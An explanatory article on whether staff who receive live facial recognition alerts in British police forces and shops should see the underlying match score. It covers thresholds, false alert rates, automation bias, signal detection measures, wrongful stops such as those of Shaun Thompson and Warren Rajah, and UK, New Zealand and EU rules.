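# Should frontline staff see the match score behind an automated alert?

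## How a face match becomes an alert

Live facial recognition automatically compares faces in a video stream with a watchlist, a stored set of images of people the system's owner wants to find. Police forces use it to look for wanted or missing people in a crowd, and shops use it to spot people they have recorded as offenders. When a passing face resembles one on the watchlist closely enough, the system alerts someone nearby, who has to decide how to respond.

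Suppose that person is a shop worker. Her phone buzzes and shows two faces, one from the camera over the door and one from the watchlist, with the word "match" underneath. The customer is already walking towards the back of the shop. She has a few seconds to compare the faces, find him among the other shoppers and decide whether to speak to him. The system has computed a match score, a number for how closely the two images resemble each other. Her screen does not show it, so she cannot know whether the resemblance was very strong or only just enough to count as a match.

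The scene is invented but close to practice. Facewatch's *Download the App* advertises a phone app to British businesses. The app sends push alerts, and staff mark each one as a match or no match. Facewatch's chief executive says alerts arrive within four seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*.

### From the camera to the match score

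The software must first find the faces in each video frame, and how well it does this depends a good deal on the camera. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science body, gives the usual requirement as 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. At 80 pixels, an ordinary two-megapixel camera covers a strip only about 1.5 metres wide. Glare, rain or a lowered head can spoil the image before any comparison.

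Next the software marks a few landmarks on the face, then shifts and scales the image so that they sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the result into a template: a list of numbers, often 512 of them, which one can treat as a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction in a space of 512 dimensions. da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, counts what goes in and what comes out. A surveillance scene holds about 2 million pixel values, the aligned face 12,544, the template 512, and the comparison at the end yields one number. (da Hora regards this reduction as a reason to abolish the technology. The arithmetic holds whether or not one agrees.)

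The network learns from labelled photographs which way each photograph's vector should point. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that gives each person in the training set their own direction, called a centre. Training pulls each photograph's vector towards that person's centre and away from the others. The method also adds a margin to the angle to make the task harder, so that photographs of one person end up close together. During training, the angle between a photograph and its centre fell from around 90 degrees to around 30. Training does not fit the angle between two photographs to the probability that they show the same person, and this causes much of the difficulty in interpreting match scores.

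To compare a passer-by's template x with a watchlist template y, many systems take the cosine of the angle between them:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The match score S is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) returns a match when S exceeds 0.35, a threshold its developers chose by experiment. That corresponds to an angle of just under 70 degrees, which is closer than chance would usually produce, since two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always within about ten degrees of a right angle. Other systems, such as the one in *CipherFace* (2025), compute a distance instead, where a smaller number means a closer resemblance, so a shop worker who moves from one product to another cannot assume that a higher number means a better match.

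### From the match score to the approach

A watchlist camera repeats this comparison for every face on the list. If a match score reaches the threshold, the system sends an alert. If none does, OSAC's guidance is to delete the passer-by's image and template at once.

A camera captures many frames of a person walking past, and each frame can produce a different match score. Some systems send the alert on the first frame that passes the threshold, while others keep tracking the person and use the best frame. OSAC points out that when the alert is sent on the first passing frame, the logged score may not be the highest the person would have reached. A modest score can therefore result from either a doubtful resemblance or an early frame.

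OSAC wants each alert to contain the face from the video, the watchlist image and the details held about the watchlist person, but it does not list the match score. It also recommends adding the whole video frame so that staff can find the right person.

Staff then decide how to respond to the alert. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for live facial recognition in England and Wales, describes two police roles at this stage. An operator watches the system's screen and considers the alerts. An engagement officer on the street decides, with the operator's help, whether to approach the person. In a shop, one employee may have to do both jobs.

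Staff can approach the wrong person even when the alert is correct. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that on 27 January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London made a customer, Warren Rajah, abandon his shopping and leave. GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software* says one employee kept glancing between him and a phone before nodding to her colleagues. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both attributed the mistake to staff. On their account, the person on the watchlist was in the shop, but the employees approached someone else. If that account is correct, a match score on the phone would not have helped Rajah and might have hurt him, because the score compares the camera's image with the watchlist image and doesn't measure whether the customer staff approach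 is the person in either one.

### Gates, watchlist cameras and database searches

The same comparison serves three different jobs. At a passport gate, the traveller claims an identity and the system makes a one-to-one check, comparing the live face with one stored photograph. A watchlist camera has no claimed identity to check, so it compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, and its alerts come from this one-to-many comparison. Detectives who search a database with a still from a crime scene also make a one-to-many comparison, but they get back a candidate list of the most similar faces in ranked order.

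*Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes investigations, which set the threshold at zero, from identifications, which set it above zero. An investigation returns candidates whether or not the person is in the database, so the examiner knows that most of them must be wrong and can take time to review them. The worker who receives an alert on a phone sees one face that has already passed a threshold and is labelled a "match".

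Watchlist cameras also need a much stricter threshold than gates. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the system wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people. A gate with this setting lets through one impostor in 100,000. A camera with the same setting and a watchlist of 5,000 people compares every passer-by with all of them. If those comparisons were independent (a simplification), about one innocent passer-by in twenty would set off a false alert.

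These differences matter for the evidence because experimenters tend to use one-to-one tasks, in which a volunteer looks at two photographs and answers "same" or "different". Such tasks are easy to stage and isolate the act of comparing faces. But the volunteer usually has good pictures and plenty of time, and the experimenter decides how many of the pairs match. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran a task of this sort in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its settings*, and acknowledge that it resembles a one-to-one check. They expect their results to extend to one-to-many work, which seems reasonable, but they did not test this.

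### What moving the threshold does

A lower threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. At a strict setting, the system catches seven of the ten and sends a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else, or about ten people. At a looser setting, it catches nine, but the false alert rate rises to 0.5%, or about fifty people. Catching two more people on the watchlist therefore adds about forty false alerts. Even the strict setting produces more false alerts than correct ones because the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, is so low.

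The organisation that runs the system sets the alert threshold on this scale, often starting from the vendor's default. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises police forces to keep the false alert rate at 0.1% or below in most situations, and warns them against aiming for the highest possible catch rate. Frontline staff work with whatever threshold the organisation has set. With City Sentinel's threshold of 0.35, an alert that doesn't show the score looks the same to them whether the match scored 0.36 or 0.80.

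The threshold also changes the kind of mistake that staff have to catch. A strict threshold filters out the crude errors and leaves the close look-alikes. Edakoth and colleagues found this using pairs of different people that commercial algorithms had wrongly scored as alike, grouped by the strictest threshold each pair would have passed. When 801 untrained volunteers judged the pairs without seeing the algorithms' output, they wrongly accepted 8.5% of those in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest.

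Edakoth and colleagues present this as an unintended consequence of strict settings, and it certainly is one for the person reading a single alert. But it doesn't justify loose settings, because far fewer errors survive both checks under strict ones. Moving from the loosest band to the strictest cuts false matches about a hundredfold, while the share that reviewers let through rises about two and a half times. The volunteers had clear, front-facing photographs and no time limit, so a shop worker with a frame from a ceiling camera would probably do worse.

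### Following the machine too far, or not far enough

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. A worker shows it when she reads "match", glances at the two faces and heads for the customer. The opposite fault is overruling a correct alert, as when she decides that the man looks nothing like his photograph. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human reviewers missed the algorithm's errors and overrode its accurate decisions, especially with poor images. A remedy for one fault can easily worsen the other. Staff who learn to distrust alerts, for example, will stop fewer innocent people but also miss more of the people they are looking for.

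The percentage of correct answers cannot separate these effects, so researchers use two measures from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion, c, measures how far someone leans towards answering "same" or "different". Researchers calculate both from H, the share of same-person pairs the reviewer calls "same", and F, the share of different-person pairs she wrongly calls "same".

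d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who says "same" to 84% of same-person pairs and 16% of different-person pairs has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0, meaning she doesn't lean toward either answer. The table shows two ways she might come to say "same" more readily.

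| Reviewer | "Same" to same-person pairs (H) | "Same" to different-person pairs (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Readier to say "same", looking as carefully | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Readier to say "same", looking less carefully | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

In the middle row, she finds more of the right people but also wrongly accepts nearly twice as many of the others. She is as good at telling faces apart as before, but more willing to say "same". In the bottom row, she has become worse at telling faces apart, although a manager who counted only the correct matches would see an improvement from 84% to 90%.

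In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, the criterion, c, fell from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest only because the look-alikes were more similar, not because the volunteers had become readier to say "same". They saw the pairs in random order and could not know which band a pair came from.

A lower criterion (c) after an alert is not always a fault. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out mathematically how a person who knows an alarm's quality should use one criterion when it flags a target and another when it stays silent. An alert is evidence, so some readiness to believe it is sensible. That readiness becomes automation bias when the worker trusts the alert more than it deserves or stops comparing the faces.

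In the same model, the highest d′ a worker and a system can achieve together is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. In theory, a worker with a d′ of 2 and a system with a d′ of 3 could reach at most about 3.6 together, which is better than either alone. Would seeing the match score bring frontline staff any nearer to that limit in the few seconds they have?

One option is to show staff the match score, so that they can tell a strong alert from one that barely passed the threshold. Another is to withhold it, because an impressive number may distract them from making their own comparison of the faces. The third is to replace the raw score with something easier to read, such as a band of strength or a calibrated probability, which matches how often alerts given that probability are correct.

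## What police officers and shop staff are shown, and what the rules require

British police forces publish detailed accounts of how officers handle a facial recognition alert, including who compares the two faces and who decides whether to approach the person. But they tend not to say whether a match score appears beside the pictures. Shops and their suppliers publish less.

### Who sees a police alert

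On a Monday in spring 2026, the Metropolitan Police set up facial recognition cameras in Victoria, central London. According to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the system alerted an officer in the control van within an hour, and local officers then approached and questioned a man. The officers on the street therefore depended on what their colleague in the van passed on, whatever the screen there showed.

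The College of Policing uses the term "adjudication" for the decision made after an alert and before officers approach the person. The engagement officer has to consider why the system might be wrong, for instance because the person was eating or wearing a head covering, or because the light was dim. This has to happen quickly because the person is walking away, and the College wants the software to respond fast enough for the operator to assess the alert and pass it on, and for the engagement officer to decide.

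A match score would give staff one more thing to weigh when they review an alert. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, its main guidance for forces, calls for trained staff to review alerts but lets each force decide whether those staff see the score.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the Metropolitan Police's policy step by step. After an alert, engagement officers assess the images and decide whether the match is "viable". The operator watches the live footage, in which the software blurs the face of everyone who has not set off an alert. The judges explain how the score is used before an alert goes out, but not whether the engagement officers or the operator see it afterwards.

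Surrey and Sussex use the same NeoFace software, made by the Japanese company NEC, as the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Surrey Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, a record of the privacy risks the two forces considered, states that the alert appears on the operator's screen and that the software saves the watchlist photograph, the face from the camera and the wider frame around it. The software also saves "related metadata", which the forces do not itemise. This could include the match score, or only details such as the time and the camera.

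British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, began a pilot of live facial recognition in February 2026. Their *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) provides for alerts that show the camera image and the watchlist image to the operator or the engagement officer, and it refers to background information on why the person is of interest. The officer must consider "system performance", the conditions on the day and their own training. Without a score, the officer can consider how well the system has been working that day but can't tell whether a particular match was strong or marginal.

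At UK ports, the officer who approaches a passenger may not even receive the pictures. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for its immigration enforcement staff, the police run the equipment and a police officer reviews each alert. If that officer accepts the match, an immigration officer reviews it too. If both agree, the immigration officer sends a description of the passenger to a colleague, who approaches them and establishes their identity.

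This arrangement is hard to reconcile with another rule in the same procedures, which requires an engagement officer to be satisfied that there is a match before approaching anyone. An officer who has only a description cannot compare the faces and has to trust the two people who did. Adding the score to the police screen would not help that officer unless somebody also passed it on, and even then the score would be a poor substitute for seeing the faces.

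What the screen shows therefore matters less to some officers than to others. An operator in a van has both pictures and probably the most experience with the software, so could use a score to decide which alerts need a longer look. An engagement officer has to combine whatever the operator sends with what they see of the person in front of them. If the operator says only that the alert is "a strong one", the officer has still received a form of the score, even if no number appeared on their phone.

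### The threshold behind the alert

Officers who do not see a score can still infer something about it from the threshold, if they know the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes the Metropolitan Police's annual report, which gives a minimum threshold of 0.6 for earlier deployments and 0.64 from July 2024. South Wales Police also use 0.64, and the Home Office requires its immigration teams to use a threshold above 0.64.

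The 0.64 threshold comes from tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Surrey Police summarise the results for the version of the software they planned to use. The laboratory compared volunteers who passed the cameras with 178,000 watchlist images of other people. At a threshold of 0.64, there were no false matches. At 0.62 there were two, both from the same volunteer, and at 0.60 there were ten. The two forces concluded that 0.64 struck the best balance.

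The UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives less favourable figures. It puts the chance of recognising someone on the watchlist at 89% and the false alert rate at no more than one in 6,000 passers-by, for a watchlist of 10,000 images. These figures are for "the settings police use", but the factsheet does not give the threshold. The false alert figure is hard to reconcile with no false alerts at 0.64, so it may come from a lower threshold. The government reports a much lower rate in practice.

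The threshold is not always 0.64. Surrey Police allow a lower one for a deployment based on specific intelligence, if the reasons go into the written authority. Changing it requires administrator rights, which operators do not have. South Wales Police have a similar exception, according to Biometric Update. The Home Office also asks its teams to consider whether a particular watchlist image needs its own threshold, either at the start or as part of the operator's continuing work. An old or blurred photograph might need one.

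Two alerts on the same screen could therefore have met different thresholds. Suppose a force lowers the threshold to 0.58 to look for a dangerous suspect. An officer who assumes the usual 0.64 will take an alert at 0.59 more seriously than it deserves. Telling the officer the threshold at the briefing would correct this without putting a score on every alert. If the force uses several thresholds at once, though, the briefing would have to cover each of them, and it would be better to show the threshold for each alert on the screen.

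Essex Police used a different supplier, Corsight AI, and a threshold of 55. Biometric Update reports that the force paused its deployments while it worked with the supplier on changes to the software and the force's procedures. The 55 and the 0.64 come from different systems, so they can't be compared to tell which force was stricter.

Surrey Police generally delete the images and templates from possible matches as soon as a deployment ends, and within 24 hours at the latest, but keep the operators' and engagement officers' logs for longer. The Home Office lists what its operators should log, which includes their assessment of each alert, the decision whether to approach and the outcome, but not the score. Deletion protects the privacy of people who pass the cameras, but it could also stop a force from finding out later whether its mistaken approaches mostly followed weak matches. Checking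 this would be one of the easiest ways to learn whether officers ought to see the score. A log entry containing only the score, the threshold and the outcome would keep the necessary evidence without storing anyone's face.

### What Facewatch tells shops

Facewatch, which supplies watchlist cameras to British shops, reported 49,372 alerts in October 2025, 75% more than a year earlier (Biometric Update, *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*). According to Biometric Update, Facewatch sent nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026. Sainsbury's plans to expand the system from 55 stores to more than 200 by the end of the year.

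Staff receive these alerts as the customer comes in. Biometric Update reports that average delivery time fell from nine seconds in January 2026 to four seconds, and that the system combines two algorithms with "human review". Biometric Update does not make clear who does the review. If a Facewatch employee checks the faces before the alert goes out, the check has to fit into those four seconds. If the shop worker does the review, it adds no safeguard beyond the hurried comparison she is already expected to make when she receives the alert.

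It is also unclear whether her phone shows a score. Neither Facewatch's public statements about mistaken approaches nor Biometric Update's descriptions of the system mention one. Facewatch does publicise a single accuracy figure for the whole system. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* repeats the company's claim to be 99.98% accurate but doesn't explain what that is a percentage of.

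The answer makes a very large difference. The table compares three possible meanings, using a hypothetical shop with 10,000 customer visits a week and a watchlist of 1,000 people.

| If 99.98% is the share of... | The other 0.02% would mean... | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| alerts that name the right person | one wrong alert in every 5,000 | about 100 wrong alerts a year among 500,000 sent to all shops |
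| innocent visits that set off no alert | one false alert in every 5,000 visits | about two false alerts a week in this shop |
| comparisons between different people that the system gets right | one false match in every 5,000 comparisons | about 1,800 false alerts a week in this shop, if the comparisons were independent |

The last meaning is implausible, since no shop would keep a system that flagged a customer as a suspect every few minutes. The other two are believable, and they would justify very different reactions to an alert. If Facewatch operated in 1,000 shops, its figures for the first half of 2026 would come to about a dozen alerts per shop each week. Almost all of these would be right under one meaning, while about one in six would be wrong under the other.

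The "99.98% accurate" on a supplier's website may not apply to the alert on a worker's phone, though she will naturally assume it does. Even if it applies, it is an average, so she cannot use it to judge whether this alert is one of the strong ones. A match score is specific to the individual comparison, but it is not the percentage chance that the match is right.

According to Retail Systems, Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, defended the system by comparing three mistakes with the more than 500,000 alerts it sends each year. But those three are only the cases where someone complained and the company investigated. If a guard only follows a shopper around the store, the shopper may never learn that an alert was the reason. If the company's 99.98% figure is the share of alerts that are correct, about a hundred a year are wrong, and most of the people affected have not come forward.

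Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance commissioner who is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, told Biometric Update that shop staff follow their own company's procedures when deciding whether to watch or remove someone. By his account, Facewatch supplies the alert and the shop is responsible for how staff respond. That division is convenient for Facewatch, which also controls how much staff know about the match when they decide.

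### Which mistakes a score could catch

Staff may wrongly approach someone because the software matched an innocent person to someone else's photograph, because it correctly recognised a person who should not have been on the watchlist, or because staff walked up to the wrong customer after a correct alert. The match score measures only how similar the two images are, so it can help staff spot only the software's mistakes.

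Holgate and Farbey recount how police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station in February 2024, after the system matched him with a different man on the watchlist. Although the officers doubted he was the man they wanted, they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The Metropolitan Police later agreed to pay him a settlement.

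The judges do not record the match score, so it is unclear whether seeing it would have helped the officers. The stop took place before the force raised its minimum threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, so the match may have been too weak to trigger an alert under the later setting. But the man on the watchlist was Thompson's brother, and a close family resemblance could have produced a high score, which would have given the officers a reason to put their doubts aside. In any case, they carried on despite a warning sign from their own comparison of Thompson with the photograph. They needed a clearer rule about when to let him go at least as much as they needed more evidence.

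The error in Byron Long's case seems to have begun with the watchlist. Staff at a B&M store in Cardiff accused him of stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit, but the recording of that visit showed that he had paid. Biometric Update adds that he bought only £7 of cat treats that day, so the accusation may have concerned another transaction. Facewatch and B&M both blamed human error and ruled out a false match.

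If they are right, the software recognised Long correctly, and a high score would have confirmed that he was the man in the watchlist photograph. But he had not stolen anything, and a worker who saw a very strong match might have accused him with more confidence and been slower to look at the recording. B&M staff told Long that the footage was due for deletion three days later, after which he would have had no way to clear himself. For someone in his position, a link from the alert to the evidence of the original offence would be far more useful than a match score.

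Some watchlist errors may be deliberate. A former security guard who had worked at a shop with Facewatch cameras told The Guardian that staff can add people maliciously, and that he knew of 10 to 15 examples. Biometric Update repeats his claim, along with Sampson's reply that the system has strict rules and built-in controls to prevent misuse. The claim is one man's account, but a malicious entry would produce a high match score every time the victim came into the shop.

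Warren Rajah's removal from the Sainsbury's in south London is the clearest example of a mistake on the shop floor, if the companies are right that the alert concerned another customer. A high score would only have made staff more certain as they approached him. The wider camera frame that Surrey and Sussex save might have helped staff find the right customer.

"Human error" is too broad an explanation here. Fisher told The Guardian that the mistakes lay in how staff had carried out processes in the store, according to Retail Systems. That could describe a wrong watchlist entry, an approach to the wrong customer, or a worker's failure to reject a false alert, since rejecting false alerts is part of the job. When the software offers a wrong match and a worker accepts it, both have failed, and the supplier has an obvious interest in mentioning only the worker's failure. We can't tell whether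 a score might have helped without knowing what the software had produced.

Biometric Update reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had heard from 21 people with complaints about shop systems. Some were on a watchlist by mistake and others had been wrongly matched to someone on it, but there is no count for each group, so nobody can yet say what share of wrongful approaches in shops a displayed score could prevent, even in principle. In the three cases where the person is named, a score might have helped Thompson, but it would probably have made things worse for Long and Rajah.

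### What British rules require

Police forces that use live facial recognition must follow the College of Policing's guidance, the surveillance camera code, and data protection, human rights and equality law. The government lists these rules in *Police use of facial recognition* and concedes that the framework is complicated and hard to understand. In December 2025 it was consulting on a replacement.

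The College of Policing's guidance concentrates on the people who review alerts. The College wants forces to train them in how to respond to an alert and in what the technology can do. It also applies the duty to avoid discrimination to the officer who makes the decision, as well as to the software. None of this requires a force to display the match score or prevents it from doing so. But a force that displayed it would have to explain it in training and watch for signs that officers relied on it more with some groups than with others.

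Police rules limit what an officer may do with an alert, however strong the match. British Transport Police tell their officers that an alert on its own cannot justify an arrest, a search or detention, and that they should normally make further checks. The rule has no exception for high scores, so an officer who saw a score of 0.9 would need the same additional grounds for an arrest as one who saw no score. The score could still influence the officer's decision to approach and question someone. The Home Office also forbids its staff from approaching someone automatically after an alert.

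In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, to the Metropolitan Police's current policy. They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, recorded that the parties did not dispute how alerts work. The court therefore had no reason to decide what an officer should see, and it did not endorse any particular screen.

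Data protection law has a less direct effect on what staff are shown. It gives people rights against decisions made entirely by machine, and both the government and the police rely on human review to keep facial recognition outside that category. Surrey Police, for example, promise that every decision will involve a person. An officer who approved every alert without checking it properly would meet the wording of that promise while leaving the decision to the software. The forces' documents require somebody to review the match but are much vaguer about what that person needs to know.

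Shops have even less guidance, because the College's does not apply to private companies. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, investigated Facewatch and closed the case in March 2023. Bonner (2023), then the regulator's deputy commissioner, explained that the company had a legitimate purpose and had agreed to improvements, such as focusing on repeat or serious offenders and keeping vulnerable people off its watchlists.

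Those changes deal with who goes on the list. They could reduce the kind of mistake that apparently affected Long, but they do not address what a worker sees when she checks an alert on her phone. Bonner did not mention match scores when he announced the decision, and he stressed that it was not a blanket approval of Facewatch or of the technology. Nothing in his statement would stop a shop from showing staff the score or hiding it.

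### New Zealand and the European Union

New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner has published examples of how organisations might meet the accuracy rule in the country's biometrics code. In one, a shop keeps a watchlist of customers who have been violent. The Office considers it reasonable for the shop to choose a highly accurate system, given the harm a mistake could do. It also expects the shop to add people to the watchlist only when it has a good enough photograph of them.

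In another example, a company uses face recognition to control entry to a site and wrongly turns away a member of staff. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner explains that a single error of this sort would not necessarily break the rule if the person could challenge it and the company regularly reviewed its mistakes and adjusted the match settings. The examples neither require nor rule out displaying a score. They make the organisation responsible for choosing the system and its settings well, which is sensible, because a shop worker can do little about a bad photograph or a loose threshold even if she sees the score.

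The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to regulating what staff see. Its duties for high-risk systems, which include those that identify people at a distance, have not yet taken effect. Article 13 will require suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 will require suppliers to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and decide to disregard the result. Article 26 will require the organisations to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

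None of these articles mentions a match score. A campaigner could argue that staff cannot interpret an alert properly without knowing how strong the match was. A supplier could reply that an unexplained score of 0.66 is no easier to interpret, and that the duty to guard against automation bias is a reason to leave it out. The wording supports both arguments, but it rules out giving staff an output, with or without a score, that they have no means of understanding.

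Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it. A lone shop worker with a phone could not meet that requirement. The Home Office has a similar procedure at British ports, where a police officer and an immigration officer both review the match, but the immigration officer sees the alert only after the police officer has accepted it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate, so a supermarket in the EU could face a stricter check than the police.

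## The case for showing the score

Supporters of showing the match score argue that it would help staff fit their response to the strength of the alert. Staff can watch the person, ask a polite question or stop the person. The right choice depends on how likely the alert is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do. Without a score, staff have the same reason to act on every alert.

### Fitting the response to the alert

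Suppose a chain of shops receives 100 alerts. Fifty barely pass the threshold, and 20 of those are correct. The other fifty pass it easily, and 45 of those are correct. Without scores, a worker can know at most that 65 of the 100 alerts are correct. If she approaches everyone, she approaches 35 innocent people. If she decides that 65% isn't good enough and approaches nobody, the system is useless to her. With scores, she can approach the people behind the fifty strong alerts, five of whom are innocent, and watch the rest.

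These figures are invented, but the argument holds whenever high-scoring alerts are right much more often than low-scoring ones. However, it leaves out the harm done by watching. In the example, staff would still watch 30 innocent customers, and a guard who follows a customer around the shop is treating him as a suspect even if nobody speaks to him. Staff who see a high score might also be tempted to skip the polite question.

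Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, recommend that users always see the score. They reason that results close to the threshold are more likely to be wrong, so people should rely on them less. In their experiments, volunteers who saw only "match" or "mismatch" let the label sway them as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones.

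Mueller and colleagues were considering identity checks such as passport control. One of their examples is Shamima Begum, who left Britain in 2015 using her older sister's passport. Mistaking two people for one lets an impostor through at a border and leads staff to accuse an innocent customer in a shop. The mistake does harm in both places, so in that respect the advice seems to carry over. But nine in ten of the pairs in the experiments showed the same person, and the share may be far lower among a watchlist camera's alerts.

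The researchers rescaled the scores they showed volunteers, putting the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.3, and explained the scale beforehand. They also suggest teaching users what kinds of mistake a system makes. A supplier that simply added a score such as "0.66" to its alerts would be following only part of their advice.

### Explaining and challenging a stop

The transparency argument is that an officer who can see the score can share it with the person she stops. If she tells him only that the system matched him to someone on a watchlist, he has little to dispute. If she tells him that the match scored 0.65 and the threshold was 0.64, he can ask why she acted on such a narrow margin and how carefully she compared the faces. If she acts on a weak match despite her own doubts, a visible score also makes it harder for her to claim she didn't know it was weak.

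Challenging an alert later requires a record of the score, however, and a force could keep one without showing the score to its officers. The Home Office's list of what operators should log does not include the score, so a person stopped at a port might struggle to obtain it even if the screen had displayed it. Transparency is therefore a stronger reason to record the score than to display it.

Supporters of showing the score can fairly reply that many people never make a formal complaint, so the explanation they get on the spot is the only one they will receive. But if the officer never saw the score, it played no part in her decision, and telling the person about it would explain why the system sent an alert but not why she acted on it. A high score can also work against someone in Shaun Thompson's position, because an officer who can quote it will be harder to persuade.

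### Why two judges should share their evidence

The formal case for showing the score comes from research on how two people make a joint decision. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of volunteers which of two displays contained a faint target. Each display showed six striped patches for 85 milliseconds, and the target was a patch with slightly more contrast than the others. The volunteers first answered separately, and when they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

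In experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, partners of similar ability did better together than the better of them did alone. The advantage disappeared when they could tell each other only which display they had chosen. It returned when they could talk, even though nobody told them whether their answers were right. The researchers conclude that the pairs gained by telling each other how sure they were. An alert without a score resembles the version without conversation, since the worker learns the system's answer but not its strength. The result without feedback is encouraging for shops, where staff may never find out whether an alert was correct.

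The square-root limit on what a worker and a system can achieve together shows how much there is to gain. Let h be the worker's sensitivity (d′) and a the system's, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. Each has some evidence about a pair of faces, measured in standard deviations. The best rule multiplies each piece of evidence by the d′ of its source and adds the results, so that the more reliable source counts for more. The average gap between same-person and different-person pairs on this combined scale is h² + a², and the standard deviation is √(h² + a²). Dividing the first by the second gives the sensitivity of the team:

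team d′ = √(h² + a²)

A d′ of 1.5 is reasonable for an untrained worker, since the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues scored between 1.24 and 1.81, depending on how alike the faces were. The system's d′ of 2.9 is close to that of a simulated system that was right about 93% of the time in Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). Together, the worker and the system could reach a d′ of √(1.5² + 2.9²), or about 3.27.

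The table shows how many mistakes these values imply, assuming that half the pairs show the same person, that both kinds of mistake matter equally and that the worker makes perfect use of what she knows.

| Who decides, and with what | d′ | Mistakes in 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 1.5 | 2,266 |
| System alone | 2.9 | 735 |
| Worker who sees only the system's "match" or "no match" | n/a | 676 |
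| Worker who also sees the score | 3.27 | 513 |

The formal case for showing the score is that a worker who sees it makes 163 fewer mistakes in 10,000 than one who sees only the result. A worker who sees only the result cannot tell which results are borderline, so she should overrule one only when she is very sure of herself, and she improves on the system very little. If she can see the score, she can overrule a borderline result on much weaker evidence of her own and leave the clear ones alone.

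Carragher and Hancock describe the same ideal, drawing on Bahrami and colleagues and on earlier work by Sorkin and colleagues. In this ideal, the system shares its evidence, and the person judges independently, then weighs the two by how reliable each has been. They add that teams of people and algorithms rarely achieve this.

### When one judge is much better than the other

The pairs studied by Bahrami and colleagues did not achieve it either when one partner was much weaker. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. The square-root formula predicts that even a weak partner will help a little. Instead, the results fitted a different formula, in which s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities:

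team sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

When partners add up their confidence on equal terms, without allowing for one of them being less reliable, the weaker partner helps only if her sensitivity is more than about 41% of the stronger partner's. Below that, the pair do worse than the stronger partner alone.

The worker in the example has 52% of the system's sensitivity, so under this formula the two together would reach a d′ of 3.11, better than the system's 2.9 alone. But Carragher and Hancock also simulated a system that was right 97.6% of the time, with a d′ of 3.96. The same worker has only 38% of that sensitivity, and the pair would reach 3.86, slightly worse than the system alone. If workers weigh evidence this way, a shop that buys a better system could end up with staff who make its results worse.

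Later experiments with pairs of people support the limit. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, partners communicated through touch. The 14 pairs above the limit outperformed their better member, and the five below it did worse than theirs. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which the same partner was always weaker, as a shop worker would usually be beside a modern system. Pairs who talked did significantly worse than the stronger partner alone.

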